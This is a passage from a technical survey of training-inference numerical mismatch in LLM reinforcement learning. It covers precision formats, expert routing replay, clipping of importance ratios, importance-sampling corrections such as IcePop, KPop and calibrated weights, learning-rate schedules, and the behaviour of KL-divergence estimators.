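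Exact agreement has drawbacks besides slower kernels. The sampler cannot use optimised libraries that have no counterpart in the trainer, and any later change to either program could break the match. Exact agreement also helps users only if the model they use runs on the same kernels. Faster versions are appearing, however. Zhong and colleagues point to the batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek developed for its V4 model, and they regard the approach as practical for large runs.

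### Replaying expert choices

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a small layer called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the k with the highest scores, where k is small. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each expert is either selected or not, so a small numerical disturbance can change which experts process a token.

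For example, a router that selects eight experts per token might give the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts scores of 0.301 and 0.300. BF16 rounding error for numbers of this size can reach about 0.001, enough to produce a tie or reverse the order. The sampler might then use one expert and the trainer the other. Because the two experts have different weights, the resulting difference in the layer's output does not depend on the size of the rounding error. Later layers then receive different inputs and may also choose different experts.

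Routing replay prevents this by recording which experts the sampler used for every token in every layer and having the trainer use the same ones. Ma and colleagues introduced the method as R3 in 2025, and Ke and colleagues report that it reduces mismatches in expert selection and stabilises training. If one byte identifies an expert, the records for a model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers and eight experts per token in each layer take only 384 bytes per token, or about 6 megabytes for a response of 16,384 tokens.

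Replay does not remove the ordinary rounding differences inside each expert. It also distorts the probabilities when the trainer makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the router might select different experts, but replay makes the trainer use the old ones. The trainer then computes probabilities for a model with new weights and old routing, which the sampler will never run.

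A mixture-of-experts model can be trained stably without replay. Qi and colleagues stabilised theirs with FP16, which makes the scores more accurate and reversals rarer. Zhong and colleagues used identical arithmetic in the sampler and the trainer, so both chose the same experts.

### Is BF16 the root cause?

Qi and colleagues argue that floating-point precision is the root cause of the mismatch. Later experiments support their fix more than this explanation. Ke and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Thinking Machines Lab all trained stably with both the trainer and the sampler in BF16, and Ke and colleagues did so even though most of the numerical disagreement remained. BF16 rounding errors are large, but they affect the importance ratio or bias the gradient only if the trainer and the sampler round differently.

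Hugging Face's experiments suggest the same conclusion. Its small model learned to stop early at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with FP32 weights and BF16 arithmetic. It also learned when the trainer and sampler both used FP16 and when both used FP32. It failed when the trainer calculated in FP32 and the sampler in BF16, even though FP32 made the trainer more precise.

This failure seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' stable run, which also mixed FP32 with BF16 but used FP32 in the sampler. The two results could both be right, depending on how strongly the errors in the sampler and trainer are correlated. Suppose their log-probability errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The difference between the errors then has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). If one program becomes exact, that variance becomes σ², so raising the precision on one side reduces the mismatch only if ρ is below one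 half. Two programs that round in similar places make similar errors, and improving only one of them can increase the mismatch. Neither team measured this correlation, and their tasks were very different, so this is only a possible explanation. It would also account for the SwiGLU result, in which keeping more digits in the trainer increased the divergence.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead describes the mismatch as an optimisation failure that develops during the run and depends on gradient noise. The paper's remedy is to lower the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer, which it treats as an early sign of instability. This suppressed the mismatch and stabilised training without changing the number format. The growing mismatch that Qi and colleagues saw before each collapse fits this account. VeXact's stability also fits if rounding differences start a process that training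 then amplifies, because either removing the initial error or slowing the amplification would prevent the collapse.

Raising the learning rate can also help. Hugging Face's failed combination of an FP32 trainer and a BF16 sampler worked once the learning rate was ten times higher. That run had stalled because useful updates were too small compared with the noise, whereas the runs in *Beyond Precision* were unstable because harmful updates built up. Lowering the rate would probably make a stalled run worse, so the failure needs to be identified before the rate is changed.

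Independent evidence for FP16 is limited. Hugging Face's successful FP16 run was on its small stopping-early task. *FP16 vs BF16 for RL*, a page by the training library maker Unsloth, reports that FP16 was more stable and gave much smaller gradients, but it provides few details. Hugging Face also quotes an NVIDIA report that FP16 can be more stable in reinforcement learning "under certain hyper-parameter choices", a narrower claim than Qi and colleagues make.

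Unsloth also says the original comparison may be flawed, because versions of vLLM before 0.11.0 had a faulty attention mechanism on NVIDIA's A100 and similar processors. Qi and colleagues ran their 1,460-problem test on A100s and list version 0.10.0 for their two largest models, so the fault may have made some of their BF16 runs look worse than they should. It cannot explain why BF16 runs collapse in general, because Zhong and colleagues saw the same failure on newer H100 processors.

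None of these studies directly compared FP16 with BF16 after aligning the rounding. Qi and colleagues tested no selective alignment, and Ke and colleagues had no FP16 runs. FP16 reduces every source of mismatch at once, including unidentified ones, and requires only a change of settings. Aligning the rounding keeps the range of BF16, so it is safer for a model whose activations approach FP16's maximum of 65,504. In either case, it takes little effort to check first that the sampler and the trainer are both compiled or both eager.

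How much of this applies to RLHF with a learned reward model depends largely on response length. At 0.00065 per token, the gap for a 500-token chat reply would average about 0.33, or a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 38 for long mathematical solutions, based on Ke and colleagues' figures. Ordinary RLHF on short replies should therefore be less affected at the start of a run. But a learned reward leaves fewer groups with zero advantages, so more tokens contribute biased gradients.

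## Forming importance ratios and clipping them

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its importance ratio, so a disagreement between the sampler and the trainer can change how much a token contributes to an update. Depending on how the trainer forms the ratio, the same rounding error may make the ratio overflow, drop the token from the update, or bias the update without triggering any safeguard. Several methods reweight or discard the worst-affected tokens, but each introduces its own error.

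### Clipping and the sign of the advantage

The importance ratio is the exponential of a log-probability difference, written d_t here:

d_t = log π_θ(y_t) − log π_old(y_t),  r_t = exp(d_t).

PPO removes a token's gradient on only one side of the clipping interval, and the sign of the advantage determines which side. The table shows the gradient for ε = 0.2.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
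|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Flows | Flows | Zero |
| Negative | Zero | Flows | Flows |

Suppose the ratio has risen to 1.5. With an advantage of 1, the unclipped and clipped products are 1.5 and 1.2. PPO uses the smaller one, the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −1, the products are −1.5 and −1.2. PPO uses the unclipped −1.5, so training continues to lower the probability of a bad token that has become more likely.

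Where clipping does not zero the gradient, its weight is r_t A_t, because the derivative of exp(d_t) is exp(d_t). When the advantage is negative, the magnitude of this weight has no upper limit. A token with a ratio of 50 gets fifty times the weight of a token with the same negative advantage and a ratio of 1.

### Overflow and clamping

FP32 can hold exp(d) only up to d ≈ 88.7. At d = 90 the exact ratio is about 1.2 × 10³⁹ and the computed one is infinity. The consequences follow from arithmetic, whatever the source of the reward:

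- With a negative advantage, PPO selects the infinite product and the loss becomes infinite, which is at least easy to notice.
- With an advantage of exactly zero, the program multiplies infinity by zero, and the loss is NaN.
- With a positive advantage, PPO selects the clipped product, 1.2 A, and the loss looks normal. The backward pass still fails, as it can with `where`: the unselected product's zero gradient meets the infinite derivative of exp(d), and the resulting NaN spreads to every weight that influenced the token.

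A single sampled token should almost never have a log-ratio of 90, because the old policy would have had to pick a token with a probability below e⁻⁹⁰. Padding positions can have a log-ratio this large if the program fills them with meaningless log-probabilities, and so can tokens in a batch where the two sets of log-probabilities are misaligned by one token. The log-ratio of a whole response reaches 90 more easily, because a difference of 0.09 per token over 1,000 tokens is enough.

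To prevent overflow, implementations usually clamp the log-ratio d_t before exponentiating it, for instance r_t = exp(clamp(d_t, −20, 20)). The largest possible ratio is then e²⁰, about 485 million, which is well within FP32's range. FP16 would need a bound of at most about 11. Clamping does not help if d_t is already NaN, as it is when both log-probabilities are minus infinity.

The clamp has zero gradient outside its bounds. This doesn't affect good tokens with d above 20 or bad tokens with d below −20, because PPO's own clipping already removes their gradients. For a good token with d below −20, the lost gradient had a weight of at most 0.000000002. The clamp does remove a substantial gradient from a bad token that has become vastly more likely, which is the token that most needs correction. But that gradient would have been at least 485 million times its normal size, and limiting the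 overall gradient norm would then have shrunk every other token's contribution to almost nothing. A bound of 20 is therefore a reasonable trade-off, whereas a bound of 1 would be too tight because it would remove the gradients of bad tokens once their ratio passed 2.7.

### Two choices of denominator

After the sampler has generated a batch, the trainer can take π_old from either of two places. It can use the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded during generation, or it can recompute them in a forward pass of its own before the first update. Writing μ for the sampler's distribution and π_old for the trainer's recomputed one, the two choices are related by

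π_θ(y_t) / μ(y_t) = [π_θ(y_t) / π_old(y_t)] × [π_old(y_t) / μ(y_t)].

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* calls the first factor on the right the update ratio and the second the mismatch ratio. The update ratio measures how far training has moved the policy. The mismatch ratio, written k_t below, measures only how much the two programs' probabilities differ when they use the same weights.

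If the trainer uses the sampler's recorded probabilities, clipping acts on the product of the policy change and the mismatch between sampler and trainer. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.13. The ratio starts at 1.3, and if the advantage is positive, PPO's clipping removes the token's gradient before the policy has been updated.

If the trainer recomputes the denominator, the ratio starts at exactly 1 and the token keeps its gradient, but the mismatch remains. The sampler chooses the token less often than the trainer's policy would, so the token should have a weight of 1.3 but gets a weight of 1. As Ke and colleagues point out, clipping then limits changes in the trainer's policy but does not correct the initial discrepancy. The gradient in the first update can therefore be biased even when no tokens are clipped.

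Neither the sampler's recorded log-probabilities nor the trainer's recomputed ones are a safe denominator by themselves. In the GRPO runs of Zhong and colleagues, training with vLLM failed with both. Using the recorded values saves a forward pass, and they are needed to measure the mismatch between sampler and trainer. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch*, the recorded value must be the raw one from the moment of sampling. Software may also switch between the two sources automatically. For example, the documentation of Swift, a training framework, describes a filter for stale responses with negative advantages that uses the sampler's log-probabilities when they are available and the trainer's otherwise.

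### Phantom clipping in the Hugging Face study

Hugging Face traced how a precision gap in the ratio can stop a run from learning. Its asynchronous GRPO trainer calculated the ratio's denominator from the sampler's recorded log-probabilities. On the stopping-early task with Qwen3-0.6B, the best policy was to end every response immediately. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a BF16 sampler, a BF16 trainer raised the average reward from −109 to −20 within 100 steps, while the reward with an FP32 trainer stayed between −101 and −96.

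To find out why, Hugging Face ran an extra BF16 forward pass at every step, with the trainer's current weights, and used it to split the log-ratio into two parts:

d_t = c_t + g_t,

c_t = log π_θ^BF16(y_t) − log μ(y_t),  g_t = log π_θ^FP32(y_t) − log π_θ^BF16(y_t).

The first part, c_t, is the change in the policy since the sampler generated the response, measured in BF16, plus any small remaining differences between the two programs. The second part, g_t, is the precision gap between two calculations with identical weights, so none of it comes from learning.

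The gap was exactly zero at all 100 steps of the BF16 run. In the FP32 run, its average size was 0.076, and it reached 3.05 on single tokens. The gap could exceed the real change in the policy during the first three steps, and it averaged about a third of that change over the whole run. Gaps were about fifty times as large for rare tokens as for common ones.

A gap of this size is enough to trigger clipping. Suppose a token has a positive advantage, its probability has not changed (c_t = 0), and g_t = 0.25. Its ratio is e^0.25 ≈ 1.28, which is above the clipping limit of 1.2. PPO sets the token's gradient to zero, as if training had already made the token 28 percent more likely. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. At step 3, when the policy had barely changed, PPO clipped 13.5 percent of tokens in the FP32 run and 1.0 percent in the BF16 run.

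Hugging Face then changed the failing run in several ways. The FP32 forward and backward passes stayed the same throughout.

| Change to the ratio or the loss | Did the model learn? | Highest KL divergence from the sampling policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.25 |
| Set every ratio to 1 | Yes | 8.5 |
| Compute the ratio from the extra BF16 pass | Yes | 1.5 |
| Raise ε from 0.2 to 10, which in effect disables clipping | Yes | 1.2 |
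| Use the clipped product as a fixed weight on log π_θ | Yes | 15.9 |
| Same, after subtracting the mean weight | Yes | 5.8 |

The run with ε = 10 is the most informative because it removed only the clipping. The gap was still in every ratio and every gradient, yet the model learned about as well as in the BF16 run. The fixed-weight versions also suggest that clipping does harm by blocking gradients, since they keep PPO's clipped values but let a gradient reach every token. They also let the policy move much further in a few steps, as the KL column shows.

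These experiments also ruled out the explanation that FP32 gradients point in a direction that does not help the BF16 sampler. After each update, Hugging Face measured how far the BF16 log-probabilities had moved in the direction of the advantages. In both original runs, the log-probabilities moved by about 0.016 per token, but the movement in the direction of the advantages was 0.00128 in the BF16 run and only 0.00023 in the FP32 run. Setting every ratio to 1 removed the gap from the ratio, and the FP32 gradients then produced a movement of 0.00443 in that direction.

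The evidence is against the other explanation, that the factor exp(g_t) gives some tokens too much weight and others too little. This distortion averaged about 8 percent, but the average weight per token hardly differed between the runs (−0.238 and −0.258), and the run with ε = 10 succeeded with the distortion still present.

A large gap is also not harmful by itself. In the two repaired runs that removed the gap from the ratio, its average size eventually reached 9, but it did no damage because it never entered the loss. It grew that large because the model had become almost certain to stop, which made every other token extremely rare.

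The number of affected tokens is less certain than the mechanism. Hugging Face reports that 17.2 percent of tokens were phantom-clipped at step 5 and estimates about 18 percent later on, but both figures include tokens beyond either limit. PPO removes the gradient only above the upper limit for tokens with positive advantage and only below the lower limit for those with negative advantage. If the gap is nearly unrelated to the advantage, as the measured correlation of 0.0094 suggests, about half of the counted tokens lose their gradient. The 17.2 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with a separate diagnostic run that used the same settings, where the gap had shifted the ratio by more than 10 percent for only 13.3 percent of tokens by step 10. That is too few for the gap to have moved 17 percent of tokens from a ratio of 1 past a 20 percent limit at step 5.

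The small model and trivial task limit what these repairs show. Disabling clipping was harmless there because the policy was rewarded for shorter responses and moved quickly towards them. Hugging Face warns that with a learned reward model, a policy that moves that quickly may exploit flaws in the reward instead. It recommends using the same format in both programs or, where that is impossible, computing the ratio from an extra BF16 pass.

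Phantom clipping probably explains few of the collapses in longer mathematics runs. When both programs use BF16, Ke and colleagues' figures imply a typical token error of about 0.036, and a token would need an error five times that size to cross the upper clipping limit. Their runs also collapsed despite recomputing the denominator, which rules out phantom clipping in the first update. Hugging Face saw the same pattern of success and failure with TRL's ordinary synchronous trainer. If that trainer also recomputed the denominator, something other than phantom clipping must have caused the failures.

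### Truncated and masked importance weights

A trainer that has both sets of log-probabilities can correct the bias by multiplying each token's PPO term by a weight that depends on the mismatch ratio:

w(k_t) · min(r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t),  k_t = π_old(y_t) / μ(y_t).

The program treats the weight as a constant in the backward pass. With w(k) = k, the weight exactly corrects for the sampler drawing some next tokens more often than others. But k is occasionally enormous, and a single token with such a large k can dominate a batch.

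Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated importance sampling for this purpose in August 2025, adapting an older statistical technique. It caps the weight at a constant C:

w(k) = min(k, C).

Masked importance sampling drops the token instead:

w(k) = k if k ≤ C, and 0 otherwise.

IcePop also drops tokens with very small ratios. Its weight is k when k lies between a lower and an upper bound, and zero otherwise. The table shows the weights for C = 2 and for IcePop's original bounds, 0.5 and 5.

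| Mismatch ratio k | Exact | Truncated | Masked | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule's bias is the part of the exact weight it removes. For a token whose weight k is above the cap C, truncation removes k − C and masking removes all of k. With the same C, masking is therefore more biased but reduces the variance further. It suits cases where a large ratio indicates a faulty calculation rather than a real difference in probability. As with padding, the program should select the weight with `where` instead of multiplying by 0 or 1, in case k has overflowed.

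In a mixture-of-experts model after rule-checked training, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* found that tokens with k above 1 accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance. The paper's bound on the gradient error was more than twenty times as large with exact weights as with no correction. Removing all the bias can therefore make the gradient estimate worse.

When the trainer, like the sampler, uses weights rounded to BF16, none of these importance ratios compares the FP32 master weights with the sampler's BF16 copy, so the ratios cannot correct for the precision lost in rounding.

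### Token weights and whole-response weights

A token's weight corrects the choice of that token given the text before it. It does not correct for the fact that the sampler also wrote the earlier text, and the trainer's policy might have written something else. Correcting for that requires one weight for the whole response, the product of its token ratios:

K = k_1 × k_2 × … × k_T.

Liu, Li and Fu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, argue for sequence-level corrections. The exact product of token ratios is unbiased, but Li and Liu (2025) show that its variance can grow exponentially with the sequence length T. They consider the bias of token-level weights tolerable when the policies differ only because of recent updates, a difference that clipping keeps small. When the mismatch is large and has several sources, such as different kernels and expert choices, they expect the bias to lead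 to collapse.

Ke and colleagues measured token errors for their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. If those errors were independent and roughly Gaussian, the variance of K would be about 1,400 for a 5,600-token response and about 0.9 for a 500-token chat reply. Whole-response weights are therefore much more practical for ordinary RLHF than for long mathematical reasoning.

Capping K at 2 or masking responses with K above 2 controls the variance but distorts the update in another way. A typical 5,600-token response from that model has K ≈ 0.026, the inverse of the 38-fold gap between sampler and trainer. Neither method changes this weight, so the response contributes almost nothing to the update. This may be why whole-response masking was stable but slow in Qi and colleagues' BF16 tests.

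Liu and colleagues' method in the training library verl can instead decide which responses to reject using the geometric mean of the token ratios, exp((1/T) Σ_t log k_t). Averaging removes the effect of length, and the same response now has a ratio of about 0.9994. But it also makes isolated errors hard to detect. If the programs disagree by a factor of 2.7 on one token, the mean of 5,600 log-ratios shifts by only 0.0002.

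Classical bounds on the error of the training objective grow with T², where T is the response length, which makes them useless for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives bounds that grow with T^1.5 and with T. Both depend on the largest KL divergence at any position in the response, which clipping each token separately cannot control. The paper's method therefore also checks the worst token, and drops the entire response if that token violates the limit. This can discard thousands of good tokens because of one bad one, and longer responses are more likely to contain a bad token.

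### IcePop and the treatment of rare tokens

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group published IcePop in September. They designed it for mixture-of-experts models and argued that truncated importance sampling stops improving as training proceeds. Later papers often credit IcePop jointly to their work and *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report published a month later on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T.

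*Every Step Evolves* compares IcePop with truncated importance sampling on Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME problems, IcePop improved the initial score of 63 percent by more than 14 percent and finished about 6 percent ahead of truncated importance sampling, in relative terms. In the full Ring-1T run, gradient norms rose rapidly and the gap between sampler and trainer widened under ordinary GRPO, and IcePop largely stopped both. The team used IcePop only for the reasoning stage and trained the later, general stage with ordinary GRPO, so the report gives no evidence about IcePop in the general stage. *GLM-5* (2026) describes another large model trained with IcePop, using β = 2 instead of Ring-1T's 5 and omitting the KL penalty.

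Eight months after publishing IcePop, the same group (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported that the gap between sampler and trainer widened during training while IcePop masked fewer tokens. The result was also sensitive to the bounds, and the gap grew dramatically with bounds of 0.4 and 5. IcePop also masked too many low-probability tokens, because a fixed bound on the ratio is in effect stricter for rare tokens than for common ones.

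An identity in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* makes this precise. Let p be the trainer's probability for the token and q the sampler's, and let δ be the difference between their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). Then

k = p/q = p + (1 − p) e^δ.

The factor 1 − p also made rounding errors largest for rare tokens. If e^δ = 4, a token with p = 0.01 has a ratio of 3.97, while a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.03. The log-odds from the two programs differ by the same amount for both tokens, but a cap of 2 affects only the rare one. On a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of δ changed by less than a factor of two as 1 − p varied over six orders of magnitude, so a given δ is about equally unusual for every token.

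Guo and colleagues' replacement, KPop, masks a token when the KL divergence between the two programs is too large, treating the choice as this token against all others. In one direction the divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A token with p = 0.02 and q = 0.01 has a ratio of 2 and a divergence of 0.004, while a token with p = 0.9 and q = 0.45 has the same ratio but a divergence of 0.45. KPop can therefore keep the first token and drop the second, whereas any fixed bound on the ratio would keep both or drop both.

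*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* proposes its own method, calibrated importance sampling, which puts one cap on e^δ instead of on k. In terms of the ratio, the weight becomes

w = min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p)),

with λ = 2.3. The cap is 3.28 for a token with p = 0.01 and 1.02 for one with p = 0.99.

Rounding causes a problem when p is close to 1. For p = 0.999 the cap is 1.0023, but the paper gives the resolution of its stored log-probabilities as about 0.005, so the cap would clip rounding errors instead of real mismatches. The formula therefore uses 0.005 whenever 1 − p is smaller than that. Without this floor, average accuracy on one model dropped from 34.78 to 29.02 percent, lower than with no correction.

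The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school problems whose answers were checked by rules. Each number is a mean over three runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncated token weights | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
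| Truncated whole-response weights | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Masked whole-response weights | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| KPop | 33.50 | 36.22 | 69.06 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |

Calibrated importance sampling has the highest average for every model, but it leads IcePop by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, while individual methods varied by up to 2.5 points between runs. The paper does not claim a clear difference between the methods on several of the benchmarks. On the two stronger models, the best and worst methods are less than two points apart, so the choice of correction mattered little there.

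A badly chosen correction can lower accuracy by far more than a good one can raise it. On the first model, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated roughly 4 percent of tokens, about the same share as the calibrated method, but accuracy fell from 28.93 percent before training to 8.88 percent. The paper attributes this drop to the cap disproportionately truncating low-confidence tokens. With a different correction, which raised the weights of tokens with very small ratios, accuracy fell to 6.01 percent.

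### Lowering the learning rate instead

*Beyond Precision* argues that such corrections treat a symptom. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with rule-checked answers, using 16 responses per problem, one update per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The paper measured the mismatch as the average absolute difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for whole responses.

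The 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch began to rise. Of the importance-sampling corrections tested, only truncated token weights prevented the collapse. The others delayed it, and most of those runs then failed more completely than the uncorrected run. This partly contradicts the results of Qi and colleagues, whose BF16 runs collapsed even with truncated token weights.

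Reducing the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small throughout training. If the mismatch were a fixed property of the two programs, the size of the updates should not affect it, so the paper concludes that training moves the weights into regions where the same rounding causes larger disagreements. The paper suggests that the loss may be sharply curved in these regions, but does not test this.

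*Every Step Evolves* derives a compatible result theoretically. Under certain conditions, the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer grows at each step by a factor of at least 1 + cη/2, where η is the learning rate and c is a positive constant. A lower learning rate slows the growth.

A standard inequality for smooth objectives shows why small updates resist noise. If L bounds how quickly the gradient of the objective J can change, and the computed gradient has a bias b and variance V, the expected improvement from one update is at least

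η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J‖² + η(1 − Lη)⟨∇J, b⟩ − (Lη²/2)(V + ‖b‖²).

For a small learning rate η, the first term, which measures progress, shrinks in proportion to η, while the last term, the noise penalty, shrinks with η². Lowering η by a factor of ten therefore reduces progress per step tenfold and the noise penalty a hundredfold. The middle term shrinks only in proportion to η, so if rounding errors consistently push against the true gradient, a lower learning rate reduces the damage per step but not the damage relative to progress.

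*Beyond Precision* starts the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and halves it at regular intervals until it reaches 10⁻⁷. Starting at 10⁻⁷ would waste the early steps, when training is stable. The paper recommends an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which response length surges. In both models, the average response suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, well before training collapsed. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the gradient error grows with the square of the length, so a response three times as long may have nine times the error.

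For the smaller model, the surge came at step 110. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. For the larger model, the surge came at step 90. An interval of 160 steps worked best, while 204 led to a decline on the 2024 AIME problems. The factor of 1.8 comes from two related models and a few intervals. Halving too early did little harm to either model, so a cautious user can choose a shorter interval with little risk.

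The schedule also helped when combined with other remedies. It stabilised a run that used masked token weights and had collapsed without it. When added to truncated token weights, which were already stable, it raised validation accuracy and reduced the spikes in the mismatch. Training in FP16 collapsed much as training in BF16 had, and the schedule stabilised that run too.

The FP16 collapse is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' results, in which FP16 prevented nearly every failure. In the table above, FP16 also gained only 0.03 to 0.27 points over no correction. FP16 reliably reduces rounding errors, but these two independent tests suggest that smaller errors do not always lead to stable or better training.

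Removing the mismatch also prevented collapse in Zhong and colleagues' runs, but the learning-rate schedule takes much less work than rewriting kernels and needs no second set of log-probabilities. But the schedule's trigger may not carry over to RLHF with a learned reward model, where responses can grow longer because the reward model scores long answers higher, or stay short while the mismatch increases.

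## Measuring distance from the reference model

The logarithm of the importance ratio usually stays near zero because the ratio compares the policy with a version of itself from a few updates earlier. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with a fixed reference model, so the gap can widen throughout a run. Most programs estimate this gap using only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. The most common estimator contains an exponential, so one token can outweigh the rest of a batch. Rounding noise in the estimator's input also adds up to a penalty even when the policy has not moved away from the reference model.

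### What the penalty is for

With the penalty, RLHF maximises

E_{y∼π_θ}[R(y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y) over responses drawn from the policy. A learned reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves far enough will find responses that it overrates. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list this over-optimisation among the problems that the penalty limits, along with drifting language and forgotten skills.

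The policy that maximises the objective is π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows that maximising the objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to the reference. Many recipes for rule-checked reasoning tasks omit the KL penalty, which gives the policy more freedom to explore and saves the memory needed to hold the reference model.

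PPO recipes usually put the KL penalty in the reward, where it affects the update only through the advantage. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where the trainer differentiates it directly. Rounding errors therefore have different effects in the two places.

### Three estimates from one sampled token

For a sampled token, let

x = log π_ref(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t).

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimators of the divergence on samples from normal distributions. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true divergence.

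| Estimator | Formula | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Spread, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Spread, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −x | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | x²/2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | e^x − 1 − x | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k1 is correct on average but very noisy, and it is negative for about half the samples. k3 adds e^x − 1, which averages to zero because Σ π_θ × (π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1. The extra term cancels much of k1's noise, and since e^x is never less than 1 + x, k3 is never negative.

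This argument holds only if the tokens come from the same distribution that supplies log π_θ. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function warns that with tokens from any other source, the result does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. In RLHF, the sampler draws the tokens and the trainer scores them, so a mismatch between the two programs also biases k3.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise in the divergence estimate by summing over the whole vocabulary at each sampled position. This needs the full output of both models, which takes far more memory than one log-probability per token.

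### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

An estimator with the right average value can still have the wrong average gradient. Let g = ∇ log π_θ(y_t). The reference log-probability is a constant, so differentiating the estimators gives

∇k1 = g,  ∇k2 = −x g,  ∇k3 = (1 − e^x) g.

The gradient of k1 doesn't depend on the reference model and averages to zero, so k1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that k2 has the correct gradient for a single choice of token, even though its value is biased. The gradient of k3 is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), with the two models swapped.

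The swap matters little when the models are close, because 1 − e^x is then almost equal to −x. If the policy has made a token 148 times as likely as the reference does, x is −5. The gradient of k2 then has a weight of 5, while that of k3 has a weight of 0.99 and stays below 1 for any negative x. If the policy has instead made the token 148 times less likely, the weights are −5 and −147. k3 therefore corrects weakly when the policy overuses a token, which is how a policy typically exploits a reward model, and very strongly when the policy produces a rare token that it has learned to avoid.

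Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with rule-checked answers. The correct gradient and the k3 gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, without a reward. These two models started far apart, and the k3 gradient did little to reduce the intended divergence.

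Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places, also with rule-checked rewards, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient, stable | Zero average gradient, often unstable |
| k3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Gradient of the swapped KL, stable |

The formula for k3 suggests why it fails in the reward. Suppose the policy gives a token a twentieth of its reference probability, so x is about 3. In the reward, k1 is then about −3, which acts as a bonus and raises the token's probability. k3 is about +16, which acts as a penalty and lowers the probability further, making the next penalty larger.

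Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward gave better results. For Qwen at β = 0.05, relative gains over k3 in the loss were 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions. For Llama, they were 16 and 4 percent. One reason may be that each token affects how far later tokens stray from the reference. A penalty in the reward can account for this effect, unlike a separate loss on each token.

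Larger values of β lowered the scores, and a code-reasoning model did best with no penalty. But when the sampler lagged 5 to 20 updates behind the trainer, both stable settings prevented the instability that appeared without a penalty. None of these runs used a learned reward, so they do not test the penalty's main purpose in RLHF, which is to protect against over-optimisation.

### DeepSeek's corrected estimator

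*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by the importance ratio r_t = π_θ/π_old. A summary, *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives the reason: the ordinary k3 gradient has no upper limit when the policy's probability is far below the reference's. The product rule shows how the correction works. Since ∇r_t = r_t g,

∇(r_t k3) = r_t [(e^x − 1 − x) + (1 − e^x)] g = −r_t x g.

The exponentials cancel and leave the gradient of k2, weighted by the importance ratio r_t. The correction works even when every r_t equals 1, if the trainer differentiates through the ratio. It is correct for each token separately but, like other token-level losses, leaves out a token's effect on later ones.

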